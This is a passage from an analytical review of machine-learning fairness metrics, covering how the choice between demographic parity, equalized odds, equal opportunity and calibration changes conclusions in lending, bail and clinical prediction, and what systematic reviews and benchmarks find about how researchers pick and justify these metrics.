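Baumann and Heitz apply the procedure to bail, using the COMPAS data. They argue that defendants who would not reoffend deserve release, and that the main concern is to spread wrongful detention equally. They therefore require equal false positive rates. With a single cut-off, their model would wrongly detain 35% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 21% of the white ones. Separate cut-offs brought both figures to 30% and reduced accuracy only from 66.8% to 66.2%. They treat recorded reoffending as the true outcome, so anyone who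 doubts the arrest records can accept their moral reasoning and still reject the result.

The same moral principle can also lead to different conclusions about one definition in different settings. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) compares a film recommender with a judge. Users of the recommender watch a film if its score gives them a better than 50% chance of enjoying it. If the scores are accurate for women but not for men, men spend more evenings on films they dislike, so the lack of calibration is unfair. Equal error rates would not solve the problem, because two groups could make equally many mistakes and lose very different amounts. If a good film is worth +1 and a bad one −1, a user who watches a film they have a 10% chance of liking loses 0.8 on average, while a user with a 40% chance loses only 0.2.

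The judge sees only a label of high or low risk, and the defendants bear the consequences. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm whenever someone who would not reoffend stays in prison. If that happens equally often to men and women who would not reoffend, neither group is worse off, even if men and women labeled "high risk" reoffend at different rates. This conclusion depends on comparing only the people who would not reoffend, because the harm averaged over all defendants could still be unequal.

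### The procedure applied to one loan decision

The lender can use the same steps to choose among its three models. If an approval benefits everyone equally and everyone has an equal claim to one, the steps lead to demographic parity and Model 2. If only people who would repay have a claim, the steps lead to equal opportunity and Model 1.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* that the case for equal opportunity rests on the assumptions that a loan is worth the same to every borrower who repays, that the consequences for defaulters do not matter, and that equality is worth having even if it leaves both groups worse off. They therefore extend the procedure so that the author can also assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome, and can aim for something other than equality. For example, the maximin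 principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, selects the option that is best for the worst-off group.

Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, a rejection is worth 0, and a default harms the borrower by some amount through debt and damaged credit. The table gives the total benefit to the 1,000 applicants in group B.

| Cost of a default to the borrower | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
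| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 240 | 270 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 184 | 178 | 180 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 150 |

Group A does better than group B in every case, with totals of 400, 360 and 300, so maximin selects the model with the highest number in each row. Model 2 is best for group B if a default costs less than a third of what a repaid loan is worth, Model 1 if it costs between a third and four-ninths, and Model 3 if it costs more. Demographic parity may therefore help group B or burden it with debt, depending on the relative cost of a default, which the confusion matrix does not contain.

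A justification for evaluating the models by equal opportunity might read:

> We compare true positive rates because refusing a creditworthy applicant is the harm that concerns us most. We assume that a loan is worth about the same to creditworthy applicants in both groups. The lender applied the same repayment deadlines to everyone, so we treat its records as accurate. We also report false positive rates because default can harm borrowers.

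This justification takes four sentences, and a reader could challenge any of them. For example, someone with evidence that loan officers had made exceptions to the deadlines would know which part of the study to doubt.

### Objections

A researcher who develops a general method for making models fairer may not know whether a bank, a hospital or a school will use it, and so may have no specific application for which to justify a fairness definition. But researchers who develop general mathematical methods face the same uncertainty and still state their assumptions. Cooper mentions Hogwild!, a method for training models on several processors at once, which relies on assumptions such as sparsity (roughly, that each update changes only a few of the model's weights). A fairness researcher could likewise state that a method equalizes true positive rates, and that this suits decisions where the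 recorded outcomes are reliable and people with a positive outcome have the main claim to the benefit. If the paper also claims to have made loan decisions fairer, the researcher can justify the definition for lending.

A compulsory statement might also become boilerplate. Authors could paste "we use demographic parity, a widely accepted measure of fairness" into every paper. Replacing the named definition with another is one way to catch this. "Equalized odds, a widely accepted measure of fairness" works just as well, so the sentence gives no reason for choosing either. The lender's statement wouldn't make sense with demographic parity, because it is specifically about creditworthy applicants. However, reviewers would have to make this check, and a requirement that nobody enforced would probably achieve little.

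Another objection is that computer scientists may lack the training to write a good justification. Baumann and Heitz acknowledge that developers usually have no training in solving ethical problems, and Hertweck and Heitz say that philosophers cannot yet offer concise rules for choosing a definition. Cooper recommends asking social scientists for help, and argues that even an incomplete list of assumptions is useful. Researchers make a moral choice whenever they pick a metric, even if they have no training in ethics, and excusing them from explaining it would only hide that choice. But the objection is a good reason to keep the requirement modest, so reviewers should ask for a relevant reason that others can examine, without expecting the author to have settled a philosophical dispute.

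The most fundamental objection is that many of these definitions are not requirements of fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that when risk is distributed differently across groups, an accurate model will naturally produce different error rates, a problem it calls infra-marginality. Forcing the rates to match can mean treating low-risk people in one group as high-risk and high-risk people in another as low-risk. Model 1 approves more people in group B than Model 3 does, and only 31% of those extra people repay. If the lender rejects people in group A with the same chance of repaying, it is treating equally risky applicants differently.

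Corbett-Davies and Goel are not satisfied with calibration either. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history, and reject creditworthy members of a minority who live in high-risk areas. Its scores would still be calibrated if minority and other applicants defaulted at similar rates within each neighbourhood. They generally prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone.

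Brian Hedden supports part of this objection with a thought experiment about people who carry coins of known bias. In one room, half the coins have a 90% chance of landing heads and half have a 10% chance. In another room, the chances are 60% and 40%. Someone predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%. Both rooms should produce heads half the time, but the false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. It is hard to see how the predictor has been unfair, having used the exact chance for every coin. Loi and Heitz find this kind of example very persuasive as proof that fairness does not always require equal error rates, but they add that unequal error rates can still be unfair. A real lender does not know each borrower's exact chance of repaying, and may estimate it less accurately for one group because it collected poorer data on that group.

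This objection is a strong reason not to present a parity metric as fairness without further argument, but a single cut-off also rests on assumptions that need justifying. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that arrest records can overstate the risk posed by minorities, and that a lender might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by using different standards for different groups. An author who applies one cut-off to everyone should therefore explain why the recorded outcomes are trustworthy and why such wider effects do not call for different cut-offs.

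## What reviews of published studies find

Requiring authors to justify their fairness definitions would change little if most already did. Several teams have systematically reviewed the literature to see what researchers do. Most recorded which metrics the papers used, but far fewer looked at why researchers chose them.

### Sixty-three metrics in medicine

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, reviewed the fairness metrics for models that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. They searched five databases for work published between 2014 and October 2024 and screened 820 records. Only 19 papers met their criteria, mostly because the others did not concern clinical prediction or fairness, or defined no fairness metric. Following up references brought the total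 to 42.

Those 42 papers contained 63 different fairness metrics, of which 19 were designed for health care. All but two of the 63 compare groups. Thirty-three depend on a decision threshold, so their values can change when a hospital moves its threshold for treatment. The true number of metrics is higher because the review left out causal definitions.

To help authors choose, Matos and colleagues drew a diagram with three questions:

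1. Are the recorded outcomes an acceptable reference? If so, the author can compare how well the model performs in each group. If they may reflect unequal access to care, the author should compare the predictions alone, as demographic parity does.
2. Should the comparison use the estimated probabilities, or the yes-or-no classifications that result from applying a cut-off?
3. If the author is comparing performance, which aspect of it matters? For probabilities, the main options are calibration and discrimination, which here means how well the scores separate people who have the outcome from people who do not. For classifications, they include individual error rates, overall accuracy and clinical utility.

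The first question is a practical version of the choice between Friedler and colleagues' two worldviews. A biopsy reliably shows whether a man has prostate cancer, so it is reasonable to judge a model that predicts biopsy results against them. Health-care spending is a poor measure of how ill people are, because less is spent on patients with less access to care. However, the review recommends caution with demographic parity and adds the condition that risk must not differ between groups. An author who distrusts the recorded outcomes will struggle to check that condition, since those outcomes are usually the main evidence about risk.

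The review places every metric in one of three classes: recommended under stated conditions, use with caution, or inadvisable. It recommends AUROC parity on the condition that authors pair it with a calibration metric. AUROC parity requires a model to have the same AUROC in every group, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The calibration metric is needed because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model halved every woman's estimated risk, the women's AUROC would stay the same, but fewer women would reach the cut-off for treatment.

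Even together, these metrics do not evaluate the cut-off. If the lender's three models used the same calibrated score with different cut-offs for group B, all three would get the same results on both metrics. The metrics are therefore better suited to a doctor who receives a risk estimate and then makes a decision than to a lender who approves everyone above a fixed score.

For decisions, the review recommends subgroup net benefit if there is a clear clinical rationale, while noting that it needs more testing. For a group with base rate p, it is

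net benefit = TPR × p − FPR × (1 − p) × w,

where w is the cut-off expressed as odds. A cut-off of 15% gives a w of about 0.18 (0.15 / 0.85), so one correct referral outweighs five needless ones. This is the same calculation as in the earlier table of benefits to borrowers, with w as the cost of a default. Subgroup net benefit was the only one of the 63 metrics that explicitly measured clinical utility.

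Matos and colleagues call equalized odds "inadvisable despite being widely used". They object that it is unclear how to combine its two error rates into one metric, that the word "odds" is misleading, and that it conflicts with predictive parity when base rates differ. The last objection is weak because it applies equally to predictive parity, which they allow with caution. The first is stronger, but it mainly concerns how authors report the result. Matos and colleagues also allow, with caution, comparisons of true positive and false positive rates if a paper reports both. An author could therefore follow their advice and still test for equalized odds by reporting two gaps instead of one.

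These verdicts are expert judgements about clinical prediction. The team did not test the metrics in simulations or on patient data, and recommends that others do so.

### The definitions researchers use

Equalized odds is much more popular among machine learning researchers. In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) searched Google Scholar, Scopus and PubMed for papers published between January 2023 and early March 2024 with relevant words in their titles. They found 76 distinct papers, 21 of which measured the fairness of a machine learning model. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) studied software engineering research. They started with 1,722 records from Scopus and ended with 95 studies, including eight found through citations.

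| Definition | Studies in Barr and colleagues (of 21) | Studies in Nepomuceno and Petrillo (of 95) | Verdict of Matos and colleagues for clinical prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal opportunity | 11 | 24 | Use with caution, alongside false positive rates |
| Demographic parity | 10 | 25 | Use with caution, if risk does not differ between groups |
| Equalized odds | 8 | 26 | Inadvisable |
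| Predictive parity | 3 | not listed | Use with caution, alongside the reliability of negative predictions |
| Calibration | 2 | not listed | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group and a discrimination metric |

The first column covers only 21 studies, so the order of the top three means little, but the same three definitions are the most common in both reviews. Barr and colleagues note that these definitions are easy to calculate because they come directly from the confusion matrix. That may explain their popularity, but it is no reason to think they suit a particular decision.

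The figure of 26 for equalized odds is the count for "average odds difference" and related metrics. Average odds difference can hide differences in error rates between groups because it combines two rates. Barr and colleagues define it by averaging the true positive and false positive rates within each group and then comparing the averages. In group A, the lender's rates are 0.80 and 0.20, which average 0.50. If a new model kept those rates in group A but had rates of 0.90 and 0.10 in group B, both averages would be 0.50 and the metric would indicate perfect equality. Yet the model would wrongly reject repayers and wrongly approve defaulters half as often in group B as in group A. The larger-gap version of equalized odds used earlier would give a gap of 0.10.

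Medical researchers also favour error rates over calibration. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) included 467 of the 11,133 papers found in five databases. Of these, 435 used group fairness metrics. Among those 435, 346 compared some aspect of performance, such as true positive rates or accuracy, and 134 compared rates of positive predictions. Only 14 considered calibration, so at most 14 could have paired it with AUROC parity, as Matos and colleagues recommend.

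Two smaller medical reviews also found that researchers rely on group metrics. All 35 studies in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* used them, and none used an individual metric. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* covered 20 studies of models built on electronic health records. Twelve used fairness metrics, all of them group metrics, and the other eight used only ordinary performance measures such as sensitivity and accuracy.

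Studies that compare conflicting definitions are less common. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 63 of the 435 papers used both performance-based metrics and metrics based on rates of positive predictions. The rest could not have shown whether their conclusions depended on the choice between, for example, equal opportunity and demographic parity. Machine learning papers also tend to report few metrics. Of the 60 papers counted in *Fair Enough* (2021), only 13 used more than five.

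All of these samples consist of papers on fairness or bias, so they cannot show how often other researchers consider the subject. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, looked instead at papers on predicting cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19, whether or not they mentioned fairness. They used Google Scholar to find highly cited papers in high-impact journals. None of the 23 cardiovascular papers or 22 COVID-19 papers evaluated a fairness metric.

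This result partly reflects how researchers labelled their analyses. Rountree and colleagues say that papers fairly commonly compared performance between groups, for example by reporting AUROC separately for men and women. AUROC parity uses the same comparison, but the researchers rarely discussed what the differences meant for fairness. Many papers also had little data on minorities. Of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half of their participants from a single group. The review covers only two diseases, and because it favoured highly cited papers, it may have missed newer work that does use fairness metrics.

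### Whether authors give a reason

The clearest evidence of missing justifications comes from a review of research on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or jobs to their users. For *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023) searched the computer science database DBLP by title, scanned 268 papers and, after adding some from other sources, analysed 157. At least two researchers read each one. They report, without giving an exact count, that most of the papers did not make clear what normative claim they were addressing or who was making it.

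Many papers treat a system as fairer if it recommends less popular items, usually without saying why recommending popular ones is unfair. This needs explaining because a film, for example, may be unpopular because it is bad. Other papers find that people who use a service often get better recommendations than people who rarely use it, and call the difference unfair. But a system has more data about its frequent users, so one would expect its recommendations for them to be better. Whether the difference is unfair depends on why the other people use the service less.

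Deldjoo and colleagues also describe a reason that could justify treating personalization as fairness. Suppose a film service gives poor recommendations to people with niche tastes, and these people tend to be marginalized in other ways, such as for their ethnicity or national origin. Matching recommendations more closely to their tastes could then be a matter of fairness. Without the assumption that they are marginalized, it may just make the recommendations better. Readers can't tell which applies unless the authors state the assumption and give evidence for it.

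The available data seem to influence the choice of problem. More than a third of the papers used one of the MovieLens collections of film ratings, although some of these collections contain no sensitive attributes. Few researchers checked whether anyone affected would agree with their idea of fairness. Of 83 technical papers, six involved people in experiments and three reported field tests. The others mostly measured how closely an algorithm met a target that the researchers took as given.

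Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed 95 software engineering studies and found that only a few clearly stated a definition of fairness, so they sometimes had to infer from the metrics whether a study was about group or individual fairness. They also classified the studies by stage of development. Only six dealt with defining the problem, which is when a team would normally decide what fairness should mean.

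*Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of 45 software engineering papers, found 19 that defined fairness as a formal, mathematical property. It reports that they did so on the grounds that fairness needs a mathematical definition because algorithms "speak mathematics". This is a reasonable argument for using a formula, but it doesn't justify choosing a particular one.

Liu and colleagues reviewed 467 clinical papers and found that only 62 explicitly reported whether the model used attributes such as race or sex as predictors. They say that many technical papers use certain datasets and attributes to demonstrate a mitigation method without clearly justifying how they handled those attributes. Removing sex from a model's inputs is a separate choice from comparing its error rates between men and women, so each needs its own justification.

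One other survey, *How is fairness measured in practice?*, explicitly addresses justification. It covers ten years of peer-reviewed studies that used real-world data to assess the fairness of a predictive algorithm, and it examines the evidence authors gave for their choice of analysis and metrics. It concludes, among other things, that the people affected by the algorithms had too little say in the studies.

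None of the other reviews reports how many papers gave a reason for their fairness definition. Their evidence suggests that papers often give no reason, especially in recommender research, but it isn't enough to estimate how often this happens across machine learning as a whole. Recording whether a paper gives a reason would be harder than listing its metrics, because reviewers would have to agree on what counts as a reason.

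### Undocumented data processing

An author can name and justify a fairness definition and still leave readers unable to repeat the analysis. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 142 papers on fair classification published up to 2021. They counted each use of a dataset in a paper as one experiment, for a total of 280, and searched the papers, supplements and code for details of how each experiment used the data.

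Of the 262 experiments that predicted an outcome, 41 (16%) did not give enough information to identify it, and 23 (9%) did not make clear which sensitive attributes they used. Ninety-eight did not report the model's inputs, and another 34 gave only enough information for an educated guess about them. Together, these two groups make up half of the 262. Source code was available for 108 of the 280 experiments (39%).

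Studies that use the same dataset can also compare different groups. The COMPAS data have six racial categories. Of 69 papers that used these data, 59 gave enough information to determine how they treated race. Thirty-eight discarded some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data as they were. In 53 of the 59, only two groups remained. Two papers could therefore both report equalized odds on COMPAS even though one compared Black defendants with white defendants and the other compared Black defendants with everyone else.

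Simson and colleagues tested how much such choices matter using a dataset of marketing calls by a Portuguese bank, where the task is to predict which clients will open a term deposit. Nine papers had used the dataset in seven different ways. They differed in the version of the data, the sensitive attribute (age, job or marital status) and how they divided people into two age groups. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each of the seven set-ups and ranked them by F1 score (a measure of predictive performance that combines positive predictive value and true positive rate) and separately by the gap in equalized odds.

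They then compared the rankings across set-ups using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.75 for predictive performance but only 0.04 for equalized odds. In one comparison, the second-fairest model under one set-up was the second least fair under another. The fairness definition was the same throughout, so readers could not have predicted the reversal from knowing the definition.

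Some of this instability is expected, because a model can have similar error rates for older and younger clients but very different ones for married and single clients. The experiment also used only one dataset. But when the team repeated it with algorithms designed to improve fairness, the rankings were again unstable. A check of papers from 2023 suggested that researchers were still handling data in much the same way, although many had adopted a newer collection of datasets called Folktables.

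Documenting the processing lets readers find mistakes, though it does not make the processing correct. Of 22 papers that used the German credit data, 10 said they had extracted applicants' sex from one of its columns. Simson and colleagues say this is a widespread error, because the column does not contain enough information to determine sex. The dataset remains popular, and 37 of Nepomuceno and Petrillo's 95 studies used it. Verma and Rubin also compared men and women in these data, so their sixteen results are better evidence of how fairness definitions disagree than of how their classifier treated women.

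## Experiments that score the same classifiers under several definitions

The experiment on the Portuguese bank's marketing data kept the fairness definition fixed and changed how researchers prepared the data. Other experiments keep the data and models fixed and change the definition, which shows how much a study's conclusion depends on the definition chosen.

### Ordinary models with no mitigation

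In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained models on widely used datasets without trying to make the models fairer. They repeated the training ten times with different random splits of the data, then scored each model under several fairness definitions. The table shows four of their results, with average gaps in percentage points.

| Prediction and groups | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
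| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Having a job, men and women | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| High income, men and women | 9.1 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Smiling in a photograph, men and women | 14.1 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), two racial groups | 16.8 | 20.1 | 29.0 |

The employment model was the fairest of the four by demographic parity, but the income model was fairer by equalized odds. The employment model's true positive rates were almost equal, so nearly all of its equalized odds gap came from its false positive rates. It classed people without jobs as employed more often in one group than in the other. Its selection rates could still match because the group with the higher false positive rate had a smaller share of people in work. Unequal base rates like these put demographic parity and equalized odds in conflict.

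The definition also affected which datasets counted as biased. Han and colleagues advised against using the employment data for fairness research because they judged its bias too small. Yet its equalized odds gap barely changed between repeats and was three times that of the income data, which they recommended. They do say that the recommendations are their own and that the metric should suit the application.

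They then compared mitigation methods and concluded that HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute, gave the best overall balance of fairness and predictive performance. The charts behind this conclusion use two measures of fairness, the gap in selection rates and the difference between the groups' score distributions. Both measure demographic parity, so the charts do not show that HSIC is also the best choice for equalized odds.

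### Which mitigation method comes first

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks from five standard datasets. They used seven kinds of model for each task, which gave 56 task-model pairs, and ran each method 50 times on each pair. One method worked on only six of the tasks.

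They measured fairness in four ways: the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and the gap in overall error rates (the share of people the model misclassifies). Their average uses the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out as they can in the version Barr and colleagues describe.

The table shows average ranks for seven of the methods, where 1 is the fairest.

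| Method | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity | Equal error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning Fair Representations | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Reject Option Classification, set for demographic parity | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Equalized Odds Post-processing | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta Fair Classifier, set for disparate impact | 7 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Reweighting | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
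| Prejudice Remover | 6 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Calibrated Equalized Odds, weighted version | 14 | 15 | 14 | 5 |

Learning Fair Representations, which re-encodes the data to obscure group membership, has the best average rank of all 17 methods on three of the metrics and the worst on equal error rates. The weighted version of Calibrated Equalized Odds, which changes some of a calibrated model's predictions at random, ranks last on the same three metrics and ties for first on equal error rates. Researchers running this experiment could therefore recommend either method, depending on which metric they chose.

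Without Learning Fair Representations in the study, each of the other three metrics would also have had a different winner: Reject Option Classification for demographic parity, Equalized Odds Post-processing for equalized odds, and the Meta Fair Classifier for equal opportunity. However, a method designed for a definition can still perform poorly on it. One version of Calibrated Equalized Odds is designed to equalize false negative rates, which is the same as equal opportunity, but its average rank on that metric is only 11.

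Some conclusions hold across metrics. Equalized Odds Post-processing is the only method with an average rank of 6 or better on all four metrics, so a researcher could recommend it without first deciding which metric matters most. However, it reduced predictive performance more often than most of the other methods did.

How effective mitigation appears overall also depends on the metric. Chen and colleagues found that the mitigation methods significantly reduced the gap in selection rates in 59% of cases, but the gap in overall error rates in only 24%.

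These ranks do not show how large the differences between methods were. The datasets are also old, and one of the eight tasks compares men and women in the German credit data, which do not reliably record sex. None of the four metrics measures predictive parity or calibration, so the experiment cannot show which methods do well on those.

### Small gaps from poor predictions

If the lender rejects everyone, both groups have a selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate of zero, so the lender satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. But it misclassifies everyone who would repay, so its error rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B, compared with 20% in both groups for Model 1. Rejecting everyone therefore scores better than Model 1 on demographic parity, the same on equal opportunity and equalized odds, and worse only on equal error rates.

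A method that makes predictions less informative can shrink several fairness gaps without treating anyone better. This probably explains some of the success of Learning Fair Representations, which harmed predictive performance more than any other method in Chen and colleagues' study, with a large and significant loss in 89% of comparisons.

Chen and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing each method with a crude alternative that replaces some of the model's predictions with the most common outcome. Reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others, either beat this alternative or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of cases. The weighted version of Calibrated Equalized Odds did so in only 13%. But they had to leave out equal error rates, the one metric on which Calibrated Equalized Odds did well, because giving everyone the same prediction does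 not close the gap in error rates.

Mitigation methods can also differ in how many people they select. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, report that on a dataset where 23.9% of people have high incomes, one method predicted a high income for 0.5% of people and another for 39.3%. They argue that most benchmarks, including Chen and colleagues', compare such results without adjusting for selection rate, although an employer or lender often has a fixed number of jobs or loans to offer. A low selection rate can also make a method look close to demographic parity. If the lender approved 10 of its 2,000 applicants, the gap in selection rates could not exceed 0.01, even if all 10 came from the same group. Comparing methods at the same overall selection rate would remove this advantage.

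*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses Lending Club loan records to test ThresholdOptimizer, a tool that takes a trained model and sets a separate cut-off for each group. The original model predicted default 2.78 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest, though they actually defaulted only 1.44 times as often. With separate cut-offs, the ratio of predicted default rates fell to 0.97, which looks almost perfectly fair.

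However, the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate of 20%. If a lender rejected everyone the new model flagged, low-income borrowers would be far worse off than before. This harm is visible only in the rates themselves. A paper that reported only the ratio would present the change as a success, and one that reported only the difference would have found little to fix, because the gap in selection rates was 0.024 before the change and 0.018 after it.

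The fairness constraint may not be the main cause of the increase. The original model used a standard cut-off, whereas ThresholdOptimizer set cut-offs to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight even though far fewer people default. That change alone would probably produce many more predictions of default. The study did not test a model with the new objective and no fairness constraint, so it cannot separate the two effects.

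### Two constraints or one model scored twice

The Lending Club test was one of eight evaluations in the same 2026 study, which used seven independent data sources. On the maths results of 395 students, ThresholdOptimizer cut the equalized odds gap between girls and boys by 64%, from 0.314 to 0.114, but cut the demographic parity gap by only 9%, from 0.237 to 0.215. For a model of health-care use, ThresholdOptimizer cut the demographic parity gap between racial groups by 81% and the equalized odds gap by 12%.

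The study adjusted each model twice, once to meet equalized odds and once to meet demographic parity, and the percentages measure each version only against the definition it was adjusted to meet. They show that the tool was better at reaching one target than the other on a given dataset, but not how the students' model would score on demographic parity after the adjustment for equalized odds. Finding that out requires scoring every version under both definitions.

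The size of the initial gap matters too. The health-care model's equalized odds gap was only 0.034 before the adjustment, so a 12% cut left it at 0.030, which is smaller than the students' gap after a 64% cut.

The study covers 21 combinations of model and evaluation. In 16 of them, the two adjustments either both reduced the gaps they targeted or both increased them. In four of the other five, the equalized odds gap shrank but the demographic parity gap grew. Follow-up checks suggest that small groups and unreliable cut-offs, rather than the definitions, explain these four disagreements. In three, excluding groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data turned the increase in the demographic parity gap into a decrease. In the fourth, setting the cut-offs on data the model had not been trained on did the same. An author who finds that two metrics disagree should therefore check for both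 problems before attributing the disagreement to the definitions.

### Four obstacles to comparing methods

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) benchmarks ten mitigation methods across seven fairness definitions, three ways of forming groups and two types of output. Its design addresses four obstacles to a fair comparison.

1. Methods intervene at different stages. Some change the training data, some change the training itself and others adjust the finished model's outputs. A lender that buys a model from a supplier may have no access to the training data. A method that adjusts outputs may need to know every applicant's sex or race, which the lender may not be able to collect.
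2. Methods handle groups differently. Some allow only two groups. Others can compare groups that combine race and sex, or can compare people by each separately.
3. Methods target different definitions. A method that can aim directly at the definition in the test is likely to have an advantage over one that cannot.
4. Some methods make yes-or-no decisions fairer, while others work on the scores behind them. The right choice depends on whether the model decides automatically or gives a score to a person who then decides.

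The choice of groups alone had a large effect on measured unfairness. Defrance and colleagues divided the largest gap between any group's rate and the overall rate by the overall rate. The lender's Model 1, which approves 44% of all applicants and 38% of group B, scores 0.14 on this measure. On a task that predicts who has public health insurance, an ordinary model scored 0.05 with two groups, 0.17 with each sensitive attribute considered separately, and 0.48 with combinations of attributes.

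They then set limits on unfairness and looked for the method that predicted best within each limit. Switching from demographic parity to equal opportunity changed the ranking of the methods only modestly. Fairret KLproj, which adds a penalty for unfairness during training, matched the ordinary model's AUROC of 81.2% at every limit under both definitions. LAFTR and Prejudice Remover also did well on equal opportunity, although neither can target it directly.

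Switching from scores to decisions had a much larger effect. Error Parity, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, had an AUROC of about 70% or less when the unfairness limits applied to scores. For decisions, with each attribute considered separately and a limit of 0.3, it reached an accuracy of 78.3%, almost as high as the ordinary model's 78.8%. Fairret KLproj had no result within that limit. Both tests used demographic parity, so a paper that names the definition but not the type of output omits a detail that can reverse the ranking.

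This result needs some caution because the measure of performance changed as well, from AUROC for scores to accuracy for decisions. Defrance and colleagues also tried only a limited number of values for the setting that controls how strongly each method pursues fairness, so a method with a missing result might still be able to meet the limit. The article itself gives results for only two of the seven definitions, demographic parity and equal opportunity. These two often agree in other benchmarks too, so the article may understate how much the ranking changes under a definition such as predictive parity.

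The benchmark also offers a rare test of a problem that Cooper and Abrams described, in which researchers judge fairer models against biased outcomes. One dataset covers 856 students and has two labels for each: whether people who read a description of the student expected them to succeed, and whether the student actually did. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the expectations. Making the models fairer reduced their accuracy when it was measured against those expectations, but fairness and accuracy improved together when the students' actual results were used instead. The methods that looked best when judged against the expectations tended to look worse when judged against the actual results. The dataset is small and the actual results may contain some bias of their own, but it shows that the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy can depend on which labels are used to measure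 accuracy.

### Metrics that move together

*Fair Enough* uses 30 metrics and seven datasets to test whether most fairness metrics measure the same thing, in which case reporting only a few would do little harm. The researchers trained an ordinary model and two versions adjusted for fairness on 25 splits of each dataset. They calculated the correlation between each pair of metrics and grouped the most strongly correlated ones into clusters. The 26 metrics that evaluate predictions fell into seven clusters, and the four that evaluate only the data fell into three. The researchers suggest deciding which kinds of fairness matter and then testing one metric from each relevant cluster.

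The largest cluster contains measures of demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Predictive parity is in another cluster, and overall error rates are in a third. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the changes that mitigation methods made to each metric. In the table, 1 means that two metrics ranked the changes identically and 0 means no relationship.

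| Pair of metrics | Overall correlation | Task-model pairs with the same pattern (of 56) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equalized odds and equal opportunity | 0.91 | 56 |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | 0.87 | 55 |
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | 0.69 | 34 |
| Demographic parity and equal error rates | −0.15 | 10 |

This is good evidence that additional metrics do not always provide independent confirmation. If a method reduces the gaps in both equalized odds and equal opportunity, the second result adds little to the first. Researchers could learn more by replacing one of them with predictive parity or overall error rates.

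The clusters are less useful for deciding whether a model is fair, because two metrics can rise and fall together while staying on opposite sides of their thresholds. On census income data, the ordinary model was unfair by six of the eight metrics in the largest cluster and fair by the other two, using the thresholds in a popular software toolkit. A researcher who chose the gap in false positive rates to represent the cluster would have passed the model, while one who chose the gap in selection rates would have failed it. On student grades, the model passed demographic parity measured as a difference but failed it measured as a ratio.

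The reduction from 26 metrics to seven clusters is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The gap in true positive rates and the gap in false negative rates are the same number with opposite signs, so their agreement was certain before the experiment. The rule for merging clusters also allowed average correlations as low as 0.43, so metrics in the same cluster can still disagree substantially.

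### When a correlation fails on new data

An author can safely leave out a metric if readers can calculate it exactly from another. For example, the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate on any dataset. A correlation found by experiment is a weaker reason to leave out a metric, because it may depend on the base rates and models used.

For demographic parity and equalized odds, a little algebra shows why. Let p be group B's base rate, and let each gap be group A's rate minus group B's. Then

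gap in selection rate = p × gap in TPR + (1 − p) × gap in FPR + gap in base rate × (group A's TPR − group A's FPR).

If the base rates are equal, the last term is zero and the gap in selection rates is a weighted average of the other two gaps. A correlation found on data with similar base rates may therefore disappear on data where the base rates differ.

The relationship can even reverse within one dataset. Suppose the lender starts with Model 3 and gradually lowers the cut-off for group B, moving first to Model 1 and then to Model 2.

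| | Model 3 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

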